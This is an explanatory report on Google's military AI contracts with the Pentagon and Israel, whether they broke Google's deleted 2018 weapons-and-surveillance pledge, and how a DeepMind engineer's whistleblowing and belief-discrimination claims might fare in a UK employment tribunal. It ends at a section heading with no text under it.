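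On 9 December 2025 Gemini became the first AI system on GenAI.mil, a platform for the Pentagon's roughly three million staff. Google Cloud (2025) described the work as unclassified, and much of it is presumably office work, which the 2018 pledge would have allowed. But the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the software would also help the military analyse video and imagery quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Picks Google AI Platform for Its Millions of Employees* (2025). Google staff had protested against this general kind of analysis in 2018. The Pentagon later added ChatGPT and Grok, and it says more than 1.3 million people had used the platform by May 2026.

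Google still turned down some work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports the withdrawal, citing Bloomberg. Google officially attributed it to a lack of "resourcing", according to the Bloomberg article that Turner quotes. So an ethics review can apparently stop a project even without a published list. But this review came only after Google had submitted a proposal and the Pentagon had accepted it for the next stage, and the public learned of the review through a leak.

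In late April 2026 Google amended its Pentagon contract to allow the use of Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The technology news site The Information reported the wording, which Reuters repeated but could not verify. According to that report, the two sides agreed that Gemini is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions about operations, and requires it to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. On 1 May the War Department confirmed that Google was one of eight companies whose AI it would use on classified networks for "lawful operational use".

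Google told Axios that it remained committed to the "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Experts who spoke to Nolan said the reported wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to respect either limit. "Should not" expresses a wish, whereas a contract would normally use "shall not". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought the terms were looser than OpenAI's, which seemed to include a real guarantee on some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, so the comparison could change. Biddle found no section on oversight in the Google papers released by September 2026, but the government had not yet released Google's contract for classified work.

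Even if the Pentagon observes both limits, they are much narrower than the ones Google deleted. The 2018 surveillance clause applied to people in any country, but the 2026 wording covers only people in the United States. The 2018 weapons clause covered weapons in general, while the 2026 wording does not apply to any weapon that a human properly supervises.

It is harder to say whether the old pledge would have prevented the 2026 agreement. Google could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and that the pledge allowed it to work with armies. But Google could not have known whether soldiers on a classified network were using Gemini mainly to choose targets. In 2018, Google cited that kind of uncertainty as one of its reasons for giving up a $10 billion contract.

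## Did the work for Israel break the pledge while it stood?

Google signed the Project Nimbus contract in spring 2021, almost three years after it published its pledge on weapons and surveillance, and removed the pledge in February 2025. For nearly four years, it supplied the Israeli government, including its military, while publicly promising not to "design or deploy" AI for certain uses. Nothing suggests that Google changed its work for Israel when it dropped the pledge.

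The engineer's supporters present his two grievances together. In Foxglove's announcement, co-director Rosa Curling says he warned colleagues about Google's work for the IDF and joined others to restore the policies that Google had abandoned. Google began supplying the Israeli military before it dropped the pledge, though presenting the grievances together could easily suggest the opposite order. Google could have dropped the pledge because its work for Israel was already breaking it. The Washington Post published its documents about the Israeli military's requests for Google's AI in January 2025, weeks before the deletion. But no published document connects the two events, and Google did not mention Israel in its stated reasons.

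If the work for Israel broke the pledge, both grievances are partly about the same conduct, and Google was misleading its staff long before it changed the pledge. If the work complied, the grievances are largely separate, and restoring the old wording would not have required Google to stop the work.

### Google's defence: a general-purpose cloud

Google has never published a full defence on this point, but its statements together form one. Under Nimbus, it rents Israel the same kind of commercial cloud it rents to banks and shops. No published evidence shows that Google designed a weapon for Israel. An image-recognition service with mostly civilian uses doesn't have injury as its "principal purpose" just because an army subscribes to it.

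The old principles give this defence some support. Under the last of its seven general aims, Google listed factors for judging how people might use a technology. One was the "nature of Google's involvement", meaning whether it was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing custom solutions. The distinction is sensible, because a steelmaker is less responsible for a shooting than a firm that machines gun barrels to order. Providing access to a standard catalogue is more like supplying the steel.

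However, Google did not write the factor as an exemption. It said the four exclusions applied "in addition to" the general aims, so a project could do well on the factors and still be one Google had promised not to pursue. Some of the Israeli work may also have gone beyond general-purpose tools. Under the draft contract that TIME saw in 2024, Google's consultants would help the Defense Ministry design its part of the cloud for several military units. If the two sides signed it, Google was integrating tools for a military customer. No comparable evidence of custom AI work has emerged.

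Google had also once treated an ordinary cloud contract as a possible breach. JEDI, the $10 billion Pentagon contract that it stopped pursuing in October 2018, was for housing government data. Yet in a statement in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, Google gave the AI Principles as its first reason for not bidding. It also had a commercial reason. *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract* (Detrick, 2018) reports that Google had wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several companies, and that it withdrew only four days before bids were due. Google may have expected to lose and used the principles as a respectable excuse to withdraw.

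Even so, Google had set a public standard in 2018 that it would not bid for a military cloud contract if it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its principles. Before it won Nimbus, its staff warned that it would have "very limited visibility" into what Israel did with the services. By the 2018 standard, that was a reason to decline, or at least to insist on the safeguards Google's consultants had recommended, but Google signed without getting all of them.

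Employees noticed the shift, though they raised it about the Pentagon. CNBC's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues* draws on audio of a November 2021 all-staff meeting. Pichai read out a question, which had received almost 1,000 votes, about why Google was pursuing JEDI's replacement after turning down JEDI over its principles. "What changed?" it read. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, answered that there would be many areas where Google could help "with no conflict to Google's AI principles". He added that several companies would share the work, so none would have to do all of it.

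That answer is reasonable for the Pentagon. Google already helped the US military detect cancer and maintain aircraft, and it could have sought more work like that and left targeting to others. But Kurian's division had won Nimbus that April on terms that, according to the Israeli Finance Ministry's lawyer, barred it from denying service to particular government bodies, so it could not serve hospitals and refuse the army.

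### What Kent Walker told staff

On 30 October 2024, about three months before Google dropped the pledge, an employee asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, how the work for Israel fitted the AI Principles. Walker replied that Google's usage rules covered everything on its public cloud. According to the transcript The Intercept obtained, he also said the contract was "designed and directed at our public cloud work" and told staff that "we take all this seriously".

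Asked about Google's conduct, Walker cited the terms of service, which limit what a customer may do with the product. The pledge limited what Google itself would build and supply. Walker did not say whether a review team had checked Nimbus against the four exclusions, or what it had found. That December, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Google's process for reviewing public sector contracts included compliance with its AI principles, but gave no findings. In 2026 the EFF was still calling on Google to disclose how it monitors and enforces compliance with the principles in Nimbus.

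The customer rules could still have helped Google keep its pledge if Google could enforce them. The contract documents cast doubt on that, because confidential Adjusted Terms of Service apparently replace the standard ones. This doesn't prove a breach, since a customer that Google can't control might never do anything the pledge ruled out. But it means Walker reassured staff with rules that probably didn't apply in the form he implied.

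Google's spokespeople also tended to narrow the pledge when they repeated it. In spring 2024 Anna Kowalczyk told The Intercept that Google would not design or deploy AI "as weapons or weapons systems, or for mass surveillance". The published pledge also covered technologies that directly facilitate injury without being weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms even if it targets only a few people. A targeting aid might therefore break the published pledge without breaking Kowalczyk's version.

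### The case for a breach

The critics' best argument rests on the word "deploy". Deploying software means putting it into use, and the supplier of a cloud service does much of that. When an Israeli official sends a photograph to Google's image-recognition service, Google's model analyses it on Google's machines, so it is hard to argue that only the customer has deployed the model. The argument is weaker where a customer rents only computing power and runs its own program, because Google then supplies the machines but has no part in the AI.

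Deployment also continues after a contract is signed. In the weeks after the war began in October 2023, Google staff handled the Defense Ministry's urgent requests for more AI, and a year later they handled one for Gemini on behalf of the IDF. Each request was a chance for Google to apply the pledge to what it knew by then, even if it had no reason in 2021 to expect a war on that scale. Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights made a similar point about legal liability when he told The Intercept that a company has to react if the risk of misuse grows, and that ignoring a growing risk increases its liability.

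The critics have more trouble with the word "directly", because the pledge's weapons clause covered only weapons and technologies that directly facilitate injury. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, argued in 2024 that armies need wider data infrastructure to fight. She told The Intercept that supplying it to weapons makers and armies "arguably implicates Google in the operations that its services support, however indirectly". That may be right as a moral argument, but Google had never promised to withhold indirect support, such as storing an army's payroll.

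To show a breach, a critic needs to identify a particular use of Google's AI whose purpose was close enough to injury or unlawful surveillance, and show that Google helped make it work. Only one published case comes near to meeting these conditions.

### The CloudEx support request

In July 2024 someone using an IDF email address sent Google's cloud division a customer support request for help making Gemini more reliable at identifying objects such as drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. A bug was causing the software to miss some of them. The sender's name matched that of a publicly listed employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company.

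The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the request public in February 2026. A former Google employee had filed a complaint in August 2025 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, and had attached internal Google documents. The Jerusalem Post also covered the complaint, but it relied on The Washington Post's reporting, so its coverage isn't independent confirmation. Nothing published links the anonymous former employee to the DeepMind engineer's case.

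According to the documents, Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. After several messages, the CloudEx employee reported that the problem had resolved itself. The sender had copied in another Google employee. The complainant alleges that this second Google employee worked on the IDF's Google Cloud account and that CloudEx was an IDF contractor. CloudEx sponsored a 2024 conference called "IT for IDF". Neither CloudEx nor the IDF responded to the newspaper.

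Google disputes the alleged breach, but in its published reply it doesn't deny that the exchange took place. A spokesperson said that staff had "answered a general use question" with the advice any customer would get, and had given no other technical help. The spokesperson also said that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, which made any meaningful use impossible.

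According to the newspaper, Google's video analysis service tracks objects free for the first 1,000 minutes and then charges 15 cents a minute. At that rate, $200 would pay for about 1,330 more minutes, which with the free minutes makes nearly 39 hours of footage. This is only an illustration, because Gemini has its own prices. That much footage would be very little for an army that flies drones around the clock, but plenty for a contractor testing whether the software works. The complaint about unreliable results would fit a test. If the copied-in employee did look after the IDF's account, the small account may have been part of a much larger customer relationship. Google's published reply doesn't mention that employee.

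The table applies the pledge's words to the request as the documents describe it.

| Words of the pledge | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Design or deploy" | The customer put Gemini to use; Google only answered a question | Google ran the model, tested it and suggested how to make it work better |
| "Principal purpose or implementation" | Gemini is a general-purpose model | The customer had set it up to find soldiers and military vehicles from the air |
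| "Directly facilitate injury" | Labelling a vehicle injures nobody, and people decide what happens next | Finding soldiers is a step towards attacking them |
| "Surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" | Armies may lawfully observe a battlefield | Footage of a populated area also captures civilians, perhaps as part of unlawful monitoring |

Google did nothing wrong on the narrow reading, but that reading leaves the word "implementation" with almost no meaning, because a general-purpose product would pass however a customer set it up. Google presumably added the word for a reason, so the broad reading is at least as faithful to the text. The size of the bill doesn't matter much under the broad reading, because the exclusions had no minimum spend. Google's point about the small account fits better under the general aims, where "scale" was one of the factors.

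Even on the broad reading, whether the work broke the pledge depends on what the footage was for, which nobody has established. The complainant asserts that the work was connected with Israel's operations in Gaza but cites no specific evidence. The list of objects doesn't establish the purpose either. Hamas has few if any armoured vehicles, so software that recognises them might have been meant for tracking Israel's own forces, for another front or for training. An army looking for drones may be trying to shoot them down before they kill someone. The surveillance allegation is weaker still, because the reported request was about military objects, not about following civilians. On the published facts, the CloudEx request is only a possible breach of the weapons clause.

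The request is better evidence that Google wasn't checking. Limited visibility doesn't explain this case, because someone using an army email address told Google's staff that the task included finding soldiers in aerial video. That resembles the work on drone footage that had led to the pledge. By Google's own account, staff treated the request as they would any other customer's. The principles promised that Google would "evaluate likely uses" of its AI, but no published account mentions anyone passing the request to the people who did those evaluations. The complainant said Google's ethics review was "robust" for their own projects but the opposite for Israel and Gaza.

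### The complaint to the SEC

The complainant argues that Google misled investors and regulators by including its AI policies in federal filings and then acting against them. The SEC doesn't enforce companies' ethical promises as such, so it would have to find both that the statements were false and that they mattered to investors.

The second requirement may be harder to meet. American courts often treat a company's ethical code as a statement of aspirations. Partly for that reason, the federal appeals court that covers California in 2017 rejected a shareholders' suit against Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had broken the company's code of conduct. The complainant can cite Pichai, who wrote in Google's 2018 announcement that the principles were "not theoretical concepts" and would affect business decisions. That sounds more like a statement of fact than most corporate codes do. But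 a single support request from an account worth a couple of hundred dollars is weak evidence that the statement was false.

The SEC declined to comment to the newspaper. Anyone can file such a complaint, and filing one doesn't automatically start an investigation. By early December 2026, nobody had reported any action by the SEC, but that is little evidence about the complaint's merits because the SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential.

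### What staff could no longer argue

Until February 2025, an employee who objected to a military project could ask whether it was on a published list. This was a yes-or-no question, but executives could answer it poorly, as Walker did, or not at all. In the summer of 2024, more than 100 employees wrote to managers and human rights staff to request a review of Google's work for the Israeli military. One employee told The Washington Post that Google ignored them.

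Since then, staff have been able to argue that a project's risks outweigh its benefits, or that Google's oversight falls short of international law and human rights. Management can reply that it has weighed the matter and disagrees, and employees can't cite a listed exclusion to prove it wrong. Biddle reports that when Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October 2026, she wrote to colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society". She was disputing the overall balance of risks and benefits, an objection staff can still raise under the new principles.

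Investors also lost a basis for future complaints when Google deleted the pledge. The CloudEx complaint could still go ahead because the deletion doesn't excuse what Google did in 2024, but nobody could bring the same complaint about a support request made in 2026. In 2025, after the deletion, Alphabet's board urged shareholders to reject a proposal for an independent audit of whether customers' military or surveillance use of Google's products contributed to human rights harms in conflict zones. The proposal listed Nimbus among its concerns. According to The Intercept, the board still cited the AI Principles as one reason no further oversight was necessary.

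The engineer's petition also came after Google deleted the pledge. He and several hundred colleagues could ask Google to restore the pledge, and they could call its continuing work for Israel wrong or unlawful, but they could no longer say that the new work broke the pledge.

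## Can these grievances support a claim in a UK employment tribunal?

An employment tribunal can decide whether Google broke employment law when the engineer lost his job, and award him compensation if it did, but it can't order Google to restore its pledge or leave Project Nimbus. His three claims, for unfair dismissal, whistleblowing detriment and belief discrimination, have different legal tests, and none requires a ruling on what Israel has done in Gaza. Google says he resigned, so the tribunal would first have to decide who ended his employment.

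### Who ended the job

An employee who simply resigns can't claim unfair dismissal. An employer dismisses someone by ending the contract. An employee is also dismissed in law if they resign because the employer has broken the contract so seriously that they are entitled to leave without notice, which is known as constructive dismissal. If the employer denies the dismissal, the employee has to show that it probably took place.

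Google would still need to show that the employee resigned. In *Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), which concerned a man who resigned in the heat of an argument, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the test is whether a reasonable bystander would have understood him to be resigning and to seriously mean it. A written notice would nearly always pass that test, but an angry remark about not wanting to work for such a company might not.

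NDTV's use of "concluded" suggests that Google may instead have inferred a resignation from something he did. *London Transport Executive v Clarke* (1981) would then be a problem for Google. Clarke, a bus mechanic, went to Jamaica for several weeks without permission, and his employer treated him as having ended his own contract. The Court of Appeal held that an employee's misconduct, however serious, doesn't end the contract by itself. The contract ends when the employer responds by treating it as over, which is a dismissal. Clarke still lost because the dismissal was fair. A resignation also normally counts as a dismissal if the employer told the employee to resign or be sacked.

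If the tribunal found that he left freely, he could still complain about how Google treated him beforehand, for example in the meetings with human resources. But he would probably get much less compensation for a discouraging conversation than for a lost job.

The disagreement over whether he lost his job in September or October 2025 could also affect whether he met the deadline for a claim. He normally had three months from the end of his employment to start the process, plus extra time for conciliation through Acas, the public body that tries to settle such disputes. Tribunals can accept late claims, more readily for discrimination than for unfair dismissal.

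### What each side must prove

The table sets out the rules that applied in autumn 2025.

| Claim | The engineer must prove | Google must prove | Minimum service | Cap on compensation for lost earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unfair dismissal | That Google dismissed him | Its main reason, and that this is a kind of reason the law accepts | Two years | A year's pay or £118,223, whichever is lower |
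| Whistleblowing detriment | That he made a protected disclosure and that Google then treated him badly | Why it treated him that way | None | None |
| Belief discrimination | That his belief is protected, and facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination | That his belief played no part, or that it justifiably objected to how he expressed it | None | None |

A well-paid AI researcher therefore has a financial reason to bring the second and third claims even if the first is easier to win.

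The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from detriment for whistleblowing, but a separate section covers employees who say they were dismissed for it. Under that section, a dismissal is automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the sole or main reason, whereas a detriment claim requires only that the disclosure had a material influence. In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal let employees use the easier test against the individual manager who decided to dismiss them, and in *Rice v Wicked Vision* (2025), it held that the employer can also be liable for that manager's decision. Foxglove describes the dismissal as contrary to whistleblowing law, so the claimant's lawyers may be bringing both kinds of claim.

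### Whether a slogan conveys information

Parliament passed the whistleblowing law in 1998 after scandals and disasters in which staff had often known of serious irregularities but were afraid to speak out, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). To be protected under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must disclose information that they reasonably believe is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing, including a crime or a breach of a legal obligation.

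In 2009 the Employment Appeal Tribunal distinguished information from allegations, using a nurse's complaint as an example. Saying "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, but telling the hospital that it isn't complying with health and safety rules only makes an allegation. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement can be both. To support a claim, it needs enough specific factual content to be capable of showing the wrongdoing. Kilraine, a council employee, had complained in a letter of "inappropriate behaviour" and "repeated sidelining", which was too vague.

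The line in the engineer's flyer that Google provides military AI to forces committing genocide falls somewhere between these examples. It identifies a supplier, a type of product and a kind of customer, but no contract, service or military unit. The flyer's question about whether readers' pay was worth it conveys no information. On its own, the flyer looks more like an allegation than a disclosure of information.

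But a tribunal wouldn't have to read the flyer in isolation. In *Kilraine* the judges said that context can supply missing detail, as when someone points at used needles on a ward floor and then accuses the hospital of breaking the rules. In *Norbrook Laboratories v Shaw* (2014) the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that several emails can together count as one disclosure. His emails and forum posts may therefore matter more than the flyer, especially if they described Project Nimbus or linked to reports about it.

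Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, drawing someone's attention to information they already have counts as disclosing it. Google therefore couldn't defeat his claim by arguing that he had nothing to disclose because newspapers had already published everything he knew.

### Colleagues and the employer

The easiest protected disclosure to prove is one made to the employer. An email to a manager qualifies, as does anything he told human resources in the meetings. A flyer left for fellow engineers is less likely to qualify, because ordinary colleagues don't usually receive complaints on the company's behalf. His lawyers could argue that he also meant the flyers for management, who evidently saw them. Google could reply that he would have written to management directly if he had wanted to inform them.

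He could also rely on the Act's stricter rules for wider disclosures, which sometimes protect people who go to the press. He would have to show that he reasonably believed the information and any allegation in it were substantially true, that he wasn't acting for personal gain, and that it was reasonable to tell the people he told. He would also have to meet one of several further conditions, such as having already told his employer substantially the same thing. If his emails to Google came first, they could therefore help protect the flyers.

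Another rule removes those further conditions if the wrongdoing is "exceptionally serious", as genocide plainly is. The tribunal would still consider whom he told. He told colleagues, a smaller audience than a newspaper's readers, which helps him, but most of them had no power to change the contract.

### Why he can be wrong about the law

The duty to prevent genocide binds states, so Google can argue that it had no such duty to breach. Before 2007 that argument might have ended this part of his case, because the Employment Appeal Tribunal had held in *Kraus v Penna* (2004) that a worker had no protection if the legal obligation he alleged didn't exist.

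Since the Court of Appeal's decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), a worker need not point to an actual offence or legal obligation if he reasonably believed that there was one (Inner Temple Library, *Whistleblower need not prove criminal or civil wrongdoing*, 2007). Babula, a lecturer, had reported that another teacher told Muslim students he wished for an attack in London like that of 11 September. Babula thought this was incitement to racial hatred. The tribunal struck out his claim because the remarks concerned religion, and inciting religious hatred was not yet a crime. The Court of Appeal reinstated the claim.

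The tribunal could therefore decide this claim without deciding whether genocide took place. It would ask whether the engineer believed that his information tended to show a breach of the law, and whether that belief was reasonable for someone in his position. He has less to cite about Google's own obligations than about Gaza, but a tribunal wouldn't expect an engineer to know the law as a lawyer would.

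This tolerance has a limit. In *Eiger Securities v Korshunova* (2017), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker must have had a legal obligation in mind, even if only roughly, and not just a feeling that something was immoral or against guidance. Google could use this against the claimant, whose flyer asked colleagues about their consciences. His best answer would be a 2025 message in which he mentioned international law.

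He may have an easier argument, because in *Hibbins v Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008) the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the Act covers wrongdoing by anyone, not only the employer. The Act also covers wrongdoing abroad, and disclosures that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken. He could argue that he was telling Google about crimes by its customer, or about danger to civilians. Foxglove describes the claim as being about Google's own failure, though the claim form may not be limited to that.

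He should meet the public interest test fairly easily. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), the Court of Appeal accepted that a dispute about the commission of roughly 100 estate agency managers could meet it, and said that the number of people affected and the seriousness of the wrongdoing both matter. He also doesn't have to prove that he acted in good faith. Since 2013, bad faith can reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter, but it can't defeat the claim.

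### Why the dropped pledge is harder to use

Supplying an army accused of genocide at least raises questions about criminal law, whereas rewriting a voluntary policy doesn't, because a company may normally change its own promises. An employee who emails colleagues that Google has removed its ban on AI weapons gives them accurate information, but that information doesn't tend to show that anyone has broken the law.

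The engineer could try to connect the pledge to a legal obligation. The former employee who complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued that Google had misled investors about its AI policies, and the Employment Rights Act covers breaches of foreign law. But the engineer would need to have believed something similar when he sent his emails. His petition, as the press has described it, asked Google to reverse a decision and didn't accuse it of deceiving anyone.

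The second grievance is more useful as evidence of what he believes. A petition against AI for weapons is consistent with believing that people shouldn't be complicit in war crimes, and a belief discrimination claim doesn't require him to have reported wrongdoing.

### Is his belief protected?

The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers to discriminate because of religious or philosophical belief. The usual test comes from *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), which concerned a man's strong belief in man-made climate change. The belief must be genuine, be a belief rather than just an opinion based on the information available at the time, concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life, have some cogency and seriousness, and be worthy of respect in a democratic society.

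The belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes probably meets these conditions. Its subject is weighty, and it's hard to see how it could offend democratic values. He can point to his campaign as evidence that he holds it sincerely. Google might argue that "complicit" is too vague, since it could cover anyone from a general to a taxpayer, but in *Grainger* and later cases the courts have deliberately made these conditions easy to meet.

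His lawyers seem to have chosen the wording carefully. Google could more easily attack a belief that Israel is committing genocide as an opinion based on current information. The magistrate in *McClintock v Department of Constitutional Affairs* (2007) lost on that ground. He objected to placing children with same-sex couples because he thought there was too little research, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal treated this as an opinion that evidence might change.

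The broad wording makes it harder to link the belief to specific statements. The Equality Act protects the expression of a belief only where the words or actions have a close and direct link to it. The flyer's question about pay probably has such a link. But the sentence about Google and genocide is a factual claim that someone who shares his belief about complicity could think false. He would answer that a belief about complicity means little unless he can say who is complicit.

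### The belief or the way he expressed it

An employer can't punish someone for a protected belief, but it can sometimes act on how they express it. The leading judgment is the Court of Appeal's *Kristie Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025). The school dismissed Higgs over Facebook posts opposing the teaching of "gender fluidity". The court held that this was discrimination because dismissal was disproportionate, even if some of the language in the posts was objectionable. Barristers at 11KBW (2025) summarise the result as making an employer liable for treating an employee worse for manifesting a belief, unless it can objectively justify the treatment.

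To use that defence, Google would have to identify something objectionable about the way he expressed his belief. It would also have to show that it was enforcing a reasonably clear rule for a legitimate purpose, and that no penalty milder than dismissal would have achieved that purpose. Tribunals consider the tone, the audience, the effect on other people's rights and on the business, and any imbalance of power.

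Some of this favours Google, because Higgs posted on her personal account outside work, whereas the engineer distributed flyers in the office during a bitter war, to colleagues who couldn't easily avoid them. Some of those colleagues had ties to Israel or to Palestinians, and others had nothing to do with the contract. A company may reasonably want to prevent staff from accusing each other of helping with genocide at work.

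On the other hand, he kept the campaign inside the company, so it did little harm to Google's public reputation at the time. No one has reported that he threatened or singled out a colleague. If Google objected only to paper on desks, it could have told him clearly to stop or given him a written warning.

The meetings could help either side. A clear instruction would help Google show that it tried something milder before dismissing him. But Foxglove says human resources discouraged messages on two subjects, which suggests that Google objected to what he was saying rather than how he said it. Google could defend a rule against all political flyers much more easily than a rule against linking Google UK to Gaza.

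### The closest precedent

The University of Bristol dismissed David Miller, a sociology professor, in October 2021 over a speech, a press comment and an email from earlier that year. He believes that political Zionism is inherently racist, imperialist and colonial and should be opposed. He had accused Jewish student groups of campaigning for Israel and of trying to get him sacked. An employment tribunal found in February 2024 that his dismissal was unfair and discriminatory.

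On 4 August 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld those findings in *University of Bristol v Dr David Miller* (2026). It sent back only one question, whether there had been a 30% chance that Bristol would later have dismissed him lawfully. Wonkhe's *The Miller judgment draws its line through students* points out that employment tribunals across Great Britain must now follow the appeal ruling, whereas the original decision did not bind them.

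The judges rejected Bristol's argument that Miller's beliefs were too political to protect. Bristol had dismissed Miller partly for his views on Zionism and partly for his remarks about students. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the first reason was enough to make the dismissal discriminatory, because the employment tribunal had found nothing objectionable in how he expressed those views.

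If tribunals apply this to the engineer, he wouldn't have to prove that Google acted only because of his belief. He would win if a non-objectionable expression of that belief was a material part of the reason, even if the company was also annoyed about the flyers on people's desks. Miller's case also shows how a claimant can prove this. The dean who dismissed him effectively accepted under cross-examination that she wouldn't have treated his remarks linking students to a cause as gross misconduct if the context had been pro-Zionist. The engineer's barrister could ask Google's managers a similar question about flyers defending Israel, or about Sergey Brin's forum post calling the use of "genocide" offensive.

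Google can use the ruling too. Miller's remarks about students fell outside his protected belief because he had defined it without mentioning students. The engineer's belief, as reported, doesn't mention Google, Israel or genocide, so Google could argue that it objected to accusations outside that belief. The tribunal also found Miller's remarks blameworthy and halved his compensation for unfair dismissal, and the appeal judges agreed. A tribunal might treat the accusation against colleagues similarly, though a professor has far more power over students than one engineer has over another.

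Bristol also made concessions that Google needn't make. It accepted Miller's description of his belief and said it wouldn't suggest that he was antisemitic. Jewish News' *Miller wins appeal, not the argument* calls the failure to challenge him "incredibly foolish" and says the ruling protects only a very specific form of anti-Zionism. Google could cross-examine the engineer about what he really believes, but would have less to gain, since few people would publicly dispute that complicity in war crimes is wrong.

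A higher court could still change the law. Bristol knew that the Employment Appeal Tribunal had to follow *Higgs*, but formally argued that it was wrong so that it could raise the point in a higher court.

### Ordinary unfair dismissal

In an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, the employer must have had an acceptable reason, such as misconduct, and must have acted reasonably in treating it as enough to justify dismissal. The claim doesn't depend on the employee's beliefs or on whether he was a whistleblower. The tribunal decides whether dismissal was within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, not whether it would have dismissed him itself, so an employer has room to be strict. In a misconduct case, it also expects the employer to have investigated reasonably and given the employee a chance to answer.

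In autumn 2025 the engineer needed two years' service to bring an unfair dismissal claim. That period falls to six months in January 2027, too late to affect him. How long he worked at DeepMind isn't public. But the Act lifts the requirement where the main reason for a dismissal relates to the employee's political opinions. Parliament added that exception after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2012 in favour of a bus driver dismissed for belonging to the far-right British National Party. If the engineer had less than two years' service, he could use the exception, but he would still have to show that his dismissal was unfair.

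Google's claim that he resigned is risky. A company that thinks an employee has resigned doesn't usually hold a disciplinary hearing, so if the tribunal decided that Google had dismissed him, Google might have no investigation or hearing to rely on. It can also argue that any dismissal was fair, as employers often do, but it would then have to explain what he did wrong and why it followed no procedure. The tribunal could still cut his compensation if a proper procedure would probably have led to his dismissal anyway.

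An employee can win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim and still lose on whistleblowing. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), an auditor had raised real concerns about a legal document, but her managers dismissed her for the way she criticised a colleague's competence. The Court of Appeal agreed that the way she made this criticism was separate from her disclosure, so the whistleblowing claim failed, but the tribunal's finding of ordinary unfair dismissal stood. Google could make the same distinction between what the engineer reported and how he addressed his colleagues.

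### What each side would want to show

The engineer's case is strongest if it is clear that human resources told him which subjects were unwelcome, he raised them again, and Google then ended his employment without a warning or a hearing. He could then win on belief discrimination without relying on the whistleblowing rules, so he would not need to prove that Google had a legal obligation or that a flyer was a disclosure to his employer. The whistleblowing claim would be much stronger if he had earlier sent a manager an email that set out facts about Nimbus and mentioned the law.

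Google's case would be strongest if it could show that the claimant resigned in his own words. Without that, it would want to show that it enforced a rule against distributing leaflets whatever the cause, that he ignored a clear instruction, and that colleagues complained about the accusation rather than his politics. It could then argue that it would have treated him the same way for a campaign about anything else.

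Neither side has published documents that would settle whose account is more accurate. The tribunal can order Google to hand over relevant records, including managers' messages about him and notes of the meetings.

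## How have other Google staff pressed the same grievances?

Other Google employees raised the engineer's two grievances years before he did. When Google won Project Nimbus in 2021, an employee named Skaf questioned whether the contract complied with the AI Principles. According to a judge's summary of her later lawsuit, published by Reason, she alleges that Google "informally flagged" her for this without formally reprimanding her. Since then, staff have written open letters, occupied offices, organised a union and resigned. They have not stopped the work for Israel or the Pentagon, but they have won a change to the contracts that barred them for life from criticising Google.

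### Open letters

In October 2021, Google and Amazon employees published a letter in the Guardian calling on both companies to withdraw from Nimbus. They said that more than 90 people at Google and more than 300 at Amazon had signed it internally, and that they were withholding their names for fear of retaliation. Skaf signed a "drop Nimbus petition" that month, probably as part of the same campaign, and Google kept the contract.

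In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind staff, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter to their leaders, according to TIME, which revealed it that August. They argued that military work went against the AI Principles, and asked DeepMind to investigate whether armies were using its technology, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent future military use. They linked to TIME's reporting on Google's contract with Israel's Defense Ministry, but said their concern was not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict".

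TIME reported that the signatories had received no meaningful response. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, had told a staff meeting in June 2024 that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Eight months later, Google deleted the pledge on which her assurance was based. That gave anyone who had accepted her answer a good reason to sign the petition that the engineer supported.

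In a third letter, in April 2026, employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work for the Pentagon. Google's agreement to do that work became public almost immediately afterwards. Breese counts over 600 signatories. Nolan reports close to 600 when news of the likely deal leaked and about 1,000 by early May, but the higher figure comes from one anonymous DeepMind researcher.

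That researcher also told Nolan that some colleagues hadn't heard of the letter, and many hadn't heard of the deal, because Google never clearly announced it. The signatures may therefore understate the opposition, though they don't show what the people who didn't sign thought. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to.

### The sit-ins of April 2024

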